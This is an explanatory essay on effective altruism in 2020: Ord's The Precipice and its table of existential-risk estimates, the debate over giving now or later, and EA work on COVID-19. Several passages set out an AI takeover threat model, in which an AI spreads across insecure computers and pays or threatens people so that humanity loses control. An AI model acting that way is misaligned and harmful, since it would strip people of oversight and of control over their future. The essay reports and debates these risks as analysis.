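# Effective altruism in 2020: The Precipice, COVID-19 and the move online

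## The Precipice and its estimate of existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. By the start of 2020 it was about ten years old. Its members donated money and chose careers mainly to reduce poverty and disease in poor countries, the suffering of farmed animals, and dangers that could ruin humanity's future. Work on these dangers had grown along with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

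A few organisations did most of the movement's work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran conferences, supported local groups and hosted an online forum. 80,000 Hours gave career advice. At Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute studied large-scale risks, and the Global Priorities Institute used philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

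Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had helped found effective altruism. His early work was on global poverty, and he started Giving What We Can, a society whose members had pledged to give more than £1 billion over their lifetimes to the charities they judged most effective. He turned his attention to the far future slowly and, by his own account, reluctantly. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) explained why he had changed his focus and argued that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of the present. The book came out in the UK on 5 March 2020 and in the US on 24 March, just as COVID-19 was shutting both countries down.

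### The argument

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recovered, or a dystopia with no way out. An existential risk is a risk of any of these. A war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity passes the point of no return, even if the deaths come centuries later, as they might with climate change.

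Ord argues from history that human power has outgrown human wisdom. He opens with the Soviet submarine B-59, which a US warship tried to force to the surface with depth charges on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been enough. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

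Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars also threaten humanity, but Ord argues that the natural risk is small because humans have survived so long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. If the risk were 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%, so survival would not be very surprising. The true risk is therefore probably near that level or lower. This argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

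The argument depends on the rate having stayed roughly steady, and it applies only to extinction, since our long survival as a species is little evidence of whether an industrial civilisation could recover from collapse. It also provides almost no evidence that man-made risks are low. Nuclear weapons, for example, were 75 years old in 2020. If they had carried a one-in-three chance of catastrophe per century, humanity would still have had about a 74% chance of reaching 2020 without one.

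Ord calls the present period the Precipice and thinks it must be short. He estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in six, and if it stayed at that level, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. The aim is to reach what he calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. If the risk were instead 1% per century, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries. Reducing the risk might still be urgent, but the present would no longer be part of a brief and decisive era, and the claim that people today live at an unusually influential time would lose much of its support.

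Ord argues for reducing existential risk by appealing to the suffering of people alive now, the trillions who might live later, a debt owed to past generations, the virtues of humanity as a whole, and the possibility that humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe. He hopes that people with different moral views will find at least one of these compelling, but not all will. Some philosophers hold that creating happy lives is no benefit, while creating miserable ones is a harm. On that view, a painless extinction could be better than a long future with some misery in it. Ord answers that we may be wrong about such questions, so humanity should survive and keep its options open. But survival can also close options, since a lasting dystopia would be as irreversible as extinction. The case for preventing dystopia is stronger across moral theories than the case for preventing extinction.

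### The estimates

Ord put his best guesses into a table. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he said it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only qualitatively. A reader who is told only that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether he means one in a million or one in ten. He also said he did not expect the book's text to compel anyone to accept his exact figures.

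| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
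| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The total of one in six roughly follows from the estimates for the individual risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each: 0.9 for AI, 0.967 for engineered pandemics, 0.967 for unforeseen risks, 0.98 for other man-made risks, and almost exactly 1 for everything else. The product is 0.82, which leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Rounding could explain the difference between this and one in six (16.7%). So could a correlation between the risks, because a world careless about one technology is likely to be careless about others.

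AI accounts for over half of the total. Without it, the 18% would drop to about 9%. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which dominate public discussion of the end of the world, together make up less than a fiftieth. Surprisingly, over a quarter comes from the two vaguest rows, "other man-made risks" and unforeseen risks. The first covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments.

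Ord's estimate of one in six also takes into account how he expected people to respond to the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for business as usual was about one in three, but he expected near misses and better arguments to make people take the danger more seriously and so remove roughly half of it. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out.

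### How Ord reaches 1 in 10 for AI

Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future in a bad way.

Ord based the first guess on surveys in which both AI researchers and the public put the chance of such a system this century at about half. He based the second on an analogy. Humans rather than orangutans decide what happens on Earth because of something broadly like intelligence, including the ability to communicate and work in groups. Building a system better at those things removes the advantage that put people in charge. Whether they stay in charge then depends on giving the system goals that fit human values, and Ord observed that researchers working on how to do this were finding it extremely difficult.

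Ord also explained how software could come to dominate the physical world. He pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that Hitler and Stalin each started as one man and came to command a large share of the world's military power by influencing other people. An AI system could spread to millions of badly secured computers and then pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. Ord thought it might well keep humans alive, but he would still count that as an existential catastrophe if they could no longer decide their own future.

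Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, raised the objection that surely nobody would switch on something so plainly dangerous. Ord replied that states built nuclear arsenals knowing the damage they could do. He added that people will disagree about the risk, and that those with the lowest estimates will be the ones who go ahead.

Ord said that a person who put the risk from AI at 2% rather than 10% would not be far from his view. With so little evidence, estimates can easily differ by a factor of five, and the sensible response would be about the same at either figure. That seems right for deciding whether to worry about AI, but the difference matters more for the total risk, which would fall from 18% to about 11%.

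### Objections to the figures

Ord wrote beneath the table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, then a researcher with Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, found this strangely confident. Asteroid risk can be estimated from counts and orbits, but there is no comparable data for AI or engineered disease. Aird thought uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain reasonable even after years of study.

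Read more charitably, Ord may only have been repeating that he meant to get the order of magnitude right, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by about a factor of three. Even so, the margin makes a large difference to the total risk, which would be about 6% if every figure were three times too high and about 47% if every figure were three times too low. Aird's worry applies mostly to overestimates, because a risk Ord put at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

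Aird also asked what "unaligned AI" includes. The clearest case is a system that pursues goals its makers never wanted. A system might also have good goals but make mistakes, obey a dictator, or give people what they ask for rather than what they would want on reflection. Even an AI system with no goals might upset the balance between nuclear powers. Ord's chapter is mostly about an AI system that seizes control. He mentions misuse and gradual dependence on machines as further threats, but does not say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it excludes them and they are not negligible, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

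Ord gave a partial answer in the March 2020 interview, where his second factor is the chance that humanity fails to remain in charge of its future. A gradual loss of control would fit that description as well as a sudden takeover, but a war that AI made more likely would not. Rule by a tyrant with obedient machines is hard to place because a human would still be in charge. It may belong with the dystopias in another row of the table.

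James Fodor challenged the book's estimates for the two largest named risks. For each risk, he listed the steps that would have to occur, gave each step a probability conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities.

Fodor estimated the risk from engineered pandemics by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be biologically possible (1%), it must become feasible to make within a century (10%), and someone must make and release it (20%). Public health measures must then fail everywhere (10%), and so must medicine (10%). The product is 2 in a million, which is more than 10,000 times smaller than Ord's 1 in 30. Fodor gives substantial reasons for his low estimate. Leaving only 7,000 people alive, near the top of the range of estimates for a viable population, would mean killing more than 99.9999% of humanity, whereas the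 deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those it infects. Changing one property of a virus also tends to worsen another. In a 2012 experiment that made bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets infected that way died. Finally, the spread of biological skill gives more people the means to make vaccines as well as weapons.

Fodor's estimate is open to two objections. First, it covers only extinction, while Ord's figure also includes a collapse without recovery, which would take fewer deaths. Second, Ord rated the risk from engineered diseases far above that from natural ones mainly because someone may be aiming at mass death, whereas evolution only favours germs that spread. A designer who sets out to defeat vaccines and quarantines makes those failures more likely to happen together, so 10% for each looks low once the earlier steps have happened. But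 neither objection raises the estimate close to Ord's 1 in 30. Ord himself noted that the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without ending civilisation there, and Fodor has good grounds to complain that Ord published no derivation of the pandemic figure for critics to examine.

Fodor and Ord both put the chance of an AI system that outperforms people at essentially everything at 50%. Fodor then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps, in which the system gains the power to dominate humanity, has a reason to do so, and keeps control permanently. His overall estimate was therefore 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. He argued that intelligence is only part of power, and that Stalin and Hitler took over existing institutions through political skill and personal loyalty, which a machine without a body would struggle to win. He doubted that an advanced AI system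 would single-mindedly maximise anything. He also thought that its goals might change over time, so a bad outcome would not have to be permanent.

The last step is the weakest. It assumes a 90% chance that people later regain their freedom from an AI system that has both the means and the motive to subdue humanity, and the mere possibility that the system changes its mind does not justify that figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in Fodor's steps with 80%, 5%, 30% and 99% and got about 1%. He then replaced the single dominant system with many systems that coordinate, and got about 8%. The same method thus yields estimates from 0.05% to 8%, depending on who fills it in. Multiplying steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it does not make the inputs more reliable.

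Fodor also argued that the deep learning of the time had fundamental limits. He said it needed huge datasets, did not generalise well, and had succeeded in games with clear scores. This part of his argument is much less convincing given the AI systems of 2026.

If Fodor's estimates of both risks replace Ord's, the total falls to between 5% and 6%. Nearly all of that comes from the unforeseen and "other" man-made risks, which Fodor did not examine. The total is still far above the natural background risk, but it depends mostly on the least explained entries in the table.

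### Revisions since 2020

In February 2024, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, explaining that most of the originals were rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

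Climate risk looked lower for two reasons. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, which was the source of many of the direst predictions. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. It was now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. The existential risk comes from extreme warming, so the narrower range implied less of it. Ord noted that people's actions had lowered emissions, whereas the new warming estimate showed that the danger had always been smaller than previously thought.

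Nuclear risk rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The New START treaty, the last major limit on US and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again, and Ord thought that stockpiles would probably grow after decades of decline. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. On pandemics, Ord weighed the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed against how quickly the new vaccines were developed.

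Ord's remarks on AI have dated the most. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and learned nothing about human values. By 2024, language models had replaced them as the leading systems. Ord pointed out that language models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals through their own actions), so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. He added that they had absorbed a vast amount of human moral judgement from text, and that their abilities might level off near the human range because they learned from human writing.

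He did allow that people would probably build agents out of language models and that a new training method might push past the plateau, and both have happened. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounted how the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said that they were "rocking the profession". METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people as long as 27 hours. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had stood since Paul Erdős posed it in 1946. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord called the result impressive, noting that it joined two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. He maintained that choosing good questions and inventing new theories were different skills that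 AI had yet to show, though these cover much less than human ability in general.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Toby Ord whether the risk from AI had gone up or down since he put it at 1 in 10, and he said he was not sure. He thought it was lucky that AI development had turned to systems that absorb human values, since nobody had chosen that direction for the sake of safety. But he also thought that companies were racing each other and would cut corners to win. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord wrote that people "shouldn't be sure" when AI will transform the world.

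By July 2026 he did have a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. He told Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months, and he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. The new date fits poorly with his 2020 calculation. He then gave even odds of smarter-than-human AI by about 2120, and he now gives even odds of something at least as dramatic 82 years sooner, so the chance for the whole century must be well above half. If it is 90%, the chance of losing control of such a system must have fallen from 20% to about 11% for the risk to stay at 1 in 10. Ord's stroke of luck might justify a drop of that size, but the racing he describes makes losing control more likely.

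Others in the field now give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting that CEA runs for leaders in AI safety and related work, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. High numbers are unsurprising from people who have made the subject their career, and some of them did not regard disempowerment as necessarily bad. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is five times Ord's figure, even though Ord's covers a broader outcome. In an earlier forecasting tournament of subject experts and forecasters with strong track records, estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile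 to 37% at the 95th. Given that spread, Ord's 1 in 10 does not look extreme, but there seems to be little agreement to support it.

### Uptake

An extract on pandemics from *The Precipice* was the most-read article on the *Guardian*'s US site on the day the book launched, according to Robert Wiblin and colleagues. Wiblin said he would now give the book to anyone who asked what 80,000 Hours does. Effective altruists ran an online reading group on it.

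Ord said in 2024 that a British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN. The prime minister was Boris Johnson, who borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent just old enough to get into serious trouble when he addressed the General Assembly in September 2021. A later prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The book may have contributed to this, but ChatGPT had been released a year earlier, and several of the most eminent AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction that spring.

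## The debate on giving now or later and the hinge of history

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe suggests that money spent on reducing the risk now is unusually valuable. But in March 2020, the month *The Precipice* came out, Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, was arguing that donors who want to do the most good should usually keep most of their money invested, perhaps for centuries. This strategy is called patient philanthropy.

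The best time to give depends on when the best opportunities come. Donors who think these exist now and will soon disappear should spend, while donors who expect them later should save, which will leave them more to spend when the opportunities arrive. The debate was therefore partly about a claim by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". On its strongest reading, this means that people alive now are at the most influential time there will ever be.

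### Trammell's case for waiting

If an investment grows by 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $131,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200. But doing good gets more expensive as the world gets richer, because an extra dollar helps a richer person less. Trammell's central argument is that investments usually grow faster than this cost, because most people are impatient.

He explained why in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Suppose a dollar invested today becomes $1.06 next year, when making someone better off by the same amount will cost 4% more. An investor who valued next year's welfare as much as this year's would accept $1.04. Investors demand $1.06 because they prefer good things sooner and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who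 gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whenever they live, can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting, which compounds to nearly seven times as much good over a century. Part of any real return also compensates investors for risk, which Trammell set aside for simplicity, so the gain from waiting is probably smaller than an estimate based on stock market returns.

Land prices reflect the same impatience. Trammell said that a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys a plot and leases it out for a century therefore gets the use of it in all later years for about a tenth of the purchase price.

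Trammell also tried the argument on a deliberately poor use of money, a gift to ordinary investors in rich countries 279 years from now. With 2% annual growth, these people would be about 250 times richer than their counterparts today, but a fund growing at 4.4% would be 165,000 times larger than the original sum. He calculated that the gift would add more to total welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He did not recommend this, and the calculation assumes that more money would still do some good for people that rich.

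Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, extended the argument to causes with several funders. He found that a patient donor among impatient ones often does best to invest everything until the fund is large enough to subsidise the others' later spending. The relative gain is greater when the patient donor has a smaller share of the money. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, described the simplest case, in which impatient funders pay for the early years and patient ones for the later years. He applied the same reasoning to COVID-19, which he thought governments and impatient donors would be willing to spend on.

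A fund could also lose its money to war or government seizure, or later trustees could spend it on something the founder would have rejected. Even a small yearly risk makes a large difference over a century or two.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Expected value of $1,000 after 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $131,000 | $17 million |
| 0.5% | $80,000 | $6.3 million |
| 1% | $48,000 | $2.3 million |
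| 3% | $6,000 | $39,000 |

These are averages over very different outcomes. At 3% a year, the fund has about a 95% chance of being gone within a century.

Trammell put the yearly risk at about 0.5%, after what he called a cursory look at institutions that were meant to last and had fairly clear values. He left out family trusts, which tend to do badly. The estimate is probably optimistic, since institutions that failed early are harder to find. His examples are also mixed. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over the long term, but Philadelphia spent its share after about a century and Boston chose low-return bonds. Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs grew to hold more than a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt, but many eventually lost their assets to the state. If large funds attract confiscation, the risk rises as a fund grows.

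Waiting to give does more good than giving now if the investment return, minus the yearly risk of loss or changed values, is higher than the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same amount of good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post, applies this test to cash gifts. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years, while income at the world's 10th percentile has grown by 2.62% a year over 35 years. If doubling a person's income is equally valuable at any starting level, the cost of helping also rises by 2.62% a year, so waiting does more good as long as that yearly risk stays below about 2.6%.

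That result is fragile. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that money loses its value faster as people get richer. On that assumption, the cost of helping rises by about 4.2% a year, and a 1% risk of loss cancels the entire advantage. The risk is also hard to estimate. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, included extinction, confiscation, economic collapse, changing opportunities and changing values in it, and thought that improving the estimate might be the most important cause in effective altruism.

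Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the present is a typical time, donors as a group should still spend a share of their assets equal to the yearly risk. At a 1% risk, they should spend 1% a year. He guessed that effective altruists were spending about 5%, which he thought was a little high. He also counted some movement building as investment, if the new recruits were willing to wait too.

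### MacAskill's case against the hinge

Trammell's rule assumes that the present is a typical time, which believers in the hinge of history deny. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued against them in an EA Forum post in September 2019 and, a year later, in a working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020).

He defines a time's influence as the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential. The definition also bears on whether to give now or later. If a donor has a 60% chance of using some money well and a person in the future has an 80% chance, the donor should pass it on, even if it earns no interest.

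MacAskill's first argument starts with how likely we should consider the hinge claim before looking at any evidence. He treats each of us as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

The same reasoning applies to centuries. If humanity lasts a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a one in a million chance before considering any evidence. To raise that to 10%, the evidence would have to favour our century by about 100,000 to 1. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by only about 3 to 1. The arguments that AI or engineered diseases make this century decisive are informal, and they mostly concern things that have not happened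 yet.

He also finds the hinge claim suspicious. If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, if we conclude that we are among the most important people who will ever live, we have more likely made a mistake in our reasoning than found the truth. People notice nearby events more than distant ones, and those who want action on extinction have a motive to conclude that the danger is large. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

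His second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery, and could not have known about most threats to humanity's survival. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed their money on to us. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of donors in 1920 and 1970. The idea of a nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and there was little anyone could have done then about AI risk. If knowledge keeps improving, people in the future will be better placed than we are.

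He accepts that the present is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single group can reach all of humanity, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2% annual growth, the economy after 10,000 years would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts would also be true of the next few centuries, so he sees little reason to single out our own lifetimes.

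### Replies to MacAskill

Toby Ord answered that the starting probability should favour early times. He proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard way of estimating how often something happens when there is little data. Under this prior, an event that has not happened in *n* tries has a 1 in 2(*n* + 1) chance of happening on the next. For a decisive event that has not happened in the 2,000 centuries of human history, that is about 1 in 4,000. Raising this to 10% would take evidence of around 400 to 1, far less than 100,000 to 1.

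MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Starting from the beginning of farming, about 100 centuries ago, raises the figure to around 1 in 200. He added that anyone using the method would have expected the most influential people to have lived already, and that the reasons for expecting early people to matter more should count as evidence instead. That may be tidier, but the evidence is strong. On his own assumptions, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so people out of a trillion trillion is tiny, yet we know we are. Given that, the one in a million trillion figure is of very little use. Wiblin said in the Trammell interview that the replies had moved him to a starting probability of about 1% for this century, and perhaps 10% after considering everything.

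In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022), also at the Global Priorities Institute, found a different problem with the starting probability. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and settle the stars, whereas Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous.

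If *N* is the number of centuries left, counting this one, the chance that ours is the most influential of them is the average of 1/*N* over all the possibilities, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance of a million more. The average *N* is about 900,000, but the chance that ours is the most influential century left is at least 10%, because if it is the last, there are no others to compare it with. Mogensen's correction seems right, although it is weaker support for spending now than it first appears. People living in the last century may have no good way to prevent it from being the last, and Trammell's model already counts extinction among the risks of waiting.

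Mogensen also argues that "influential" is ambiguous in ways that weaken the argument from growing knowledge. It is unclear whether to judge people in 1600 by what they could have achieved or by what they would have chosen with their mistaken beliefs. The line between spending and investing is also blurred, since MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending. For a longtermist, nearly everything worth doing is done for the sake of the distant future, so nearly everything could count as investment. The claim that influence has risen over time depends on leaving out much of how earlier people shaped the world that later people act in.

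Much of the argument about a million centuries matters little to a donor, because a fund with a 0.5% yearly risk of failure has less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Trammell therefore said that spending now could be right if this century were merely the most important of the next ten. But he added that even a hinge lasting 400 years would favour saving at the start, because the money would be worth so much more near the end. The case for spending now is strongest if opportunities in the next decade or so are much better than later ones.

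### Patience in practice and shorter AI timelines

By August 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was writing about an "emerging school of patient longtermism", whose members expected the best chances to shape the future to come later. Urgent longtermists thought the critical period was now. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argued that this disagreement does little to settle when to donate. The post tentatively favoured spending for both groups, but was slightly more open to urgent longtermists saving. Someone who expects a crisis in 15 years may want to save for it, while someone concerned with the next thousand years may want to pay now for research and institutions that take generations to mature.

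Founders Pledge, an organisation for entrepreneurs who promise part of their earnings to charity, spent nearly two years preparing a fund for patient donors and launched it in 2021. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* described a trust, run by a committee, that would invest its money to protect and improve the long-term future. Founders Pledge planned to make it a separate charity within about ten years. The fund opened with $1 million, about a ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that Trammell had attributed to Open Philanthropy.

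In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Bouchard also estimated that $10 billion given to GiveWell's top charities today would save at least 1.8 million lives. Invested at 7% for a century, the same money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the larger sum would save only about 1.2 million people.

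This calculation applies the condition for waiting. Bouchard assumes that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, so a 7% return cannot keep up. If the poorest countries grow more slowly, waiting could save more lives. Trammell replied in December 2025 that his argument never implied that exactly 100 years was the right time to wait. He accepted that poor people may want the money sooner, but said that donors should do what is best for the recipients and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients are. Elsewhere on the forum, he said that some, but not all, spending on global poverty should be delayed.

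Bouchard's political objection is harder to answer. A foundation that grew faster than the economy for centuries would gain enormous power without being accountable to voters. Bouchard thinks that even countries that now allow such funds would almost certainly ban them before they grew that large. US foundations must already pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which would use up the whole return in Trammell's example, although Trammell said that charitable trusts were exempt.

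Advances in AI have challenged the idea more than any of these objections have. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that anyone who expected transformative AI within about a decade should spend a lot now, and that it was unclear what to do if it was further off. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median date, money invested at 5% at the end of 2026 will have grown by only about 80%, without the advantage of centuries of compounding.

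MacAskill now makes a case for saving on a much shorter timescale. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before it. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times because markets have not priced in the explosion, and that AI workers would let charities expand without hiring people. They consider the case much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well on a large scale may take years of experience that AI labour cannot shorten.

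The plan has a more basic weakness if the main danger is losing control of AI, because safety research that must be finished before the explosion cannot be funded during it, and a donor's investments are worth little after a catastrophe. The plan also differs considerably from MacAskill's view in 2020, when he thought it quite unlikely that we were among the most influential people ever and imagined passing money down over centuries. He still sees a case for saving, but the moment he would save for may now come within the lifetimes of current donors.

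Trammell's central view has changed less. When Bouchard asked what patient philanthropy has to assume about advanced AI and other uncertainties, he replied that such considerations probably did not outweigh his point about impatience, "but they might."

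## The response to COVID-19

Many effective altruists thought they should put money and time into fighting COVID-19 immediately, despite Trammell's case for saving. For years they had ranked pandemics among the worst threats to humanity, as Ord did in his new book.

Most of the movement's money for preventing pandemics came from Open Philanthropy, which had given about $65 million to the field before COVID-19. About $20 million of this was a three-year grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a policy research group. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, and it also gave $2.97 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. That month it made an early grant for COVID-19 itself, $165,000 to test antiviral drugs. Smaller donors had given much less. In December 2020 a forum user checked the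 Long-Term Future Fund, which pools effective altruists' donations, and found five pandemic grants worth $114,000 in total, while AI had received about 19 times as much.

Some effective altruists warned about the virus early. The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and in February users of its main forum, LessWrong, were sharing advice on how to prepare. Many favoured masks well before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended them to the public on 3 April.

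### EpidemicForecasting

Jan Kulveit was working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, when the virus began to spread. In *What we tried* (2022), he recalls betting against the stock market and making ten times his money in two weeks. He also expected epidemic modellers to let down most governments. The best academic teams would advise prestigious clients in the US and UK, leaving developing countries short of forecasts. Modellers would rely on confirmed cases even though the true number of infections was far higher. Many would publish a single prediction, although ministers need to know what would happen under each policy they are considering.

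Kulveit spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act. He then recruited colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism group, and left alignment work for a year. Their project, EpidemicForecasting, combined models with the judgement of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The forecasters estimated unknown quantities, such as the real number of infections, for a few countries. The team used simple models to extend these estimates to other countries, then fed the results into a large epidemic model. Visitors to the project's website could choose a weak or strong government response and see its possible effects.

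The team's estimates of infections were often ten or a hundred times the confirmed count. The team soon received more requests for help than it could handle. It chose to advise several provincial governments in Pakistan and to join a modelling group run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and it turned away the health ministry of a country with over 100 million people.

It also advised a large vaccine manufacturer on where to run trials. The last stage of a vaccine trial needs enough participants to catch the disease, so companies have to pick places where it will still be spreading months later. Good forecasts could have brought results forward by months. But COVID-19 was so widespread that the choice of site mattered little, and Kulveit judges that the advice had little effect.

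Kulveit advised the Czech government, mostly outside the project. He helped design its contact tracing system in March 2020 and later an automatic system that tightened or relaxed restrictions as the risk changed. From March to June 2021 he helped run a scientific advisory group modelled on Britain's. A reader pointed out that Czechia had done well in the first wave but by 2022 had recorded 3,694 deaths per million people, against 2,414 in the UK. Kulveit replied that he had little influence on the first wave, and that the country then changed health minister four times, with some ministers more interested in outside advice than others. He added that Czechia counted its deaths better than its neighbours did, and that its true mortality was average or slightly low for Eastern Europe. It is hard to tell from the national figures whether the advice saved many lives.

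### Which government measures worked

In mid-March 2020 the team began to estimate how much each government measure reduced transmission. Imperial College London released an influential study of the same question on 30 March, but its dataset was too small to separate the effects of individual measures, and it used "lockdown" to refer to all of them together. Kulveit thinks this may have encouraged people to see the choice as lockdown or nothing.

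His team published its answer in *Science* that December. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) covered 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. Most of the team were rationalists and effective altruists, according to the forum post announcing the result, *FHI paper published in Science*.

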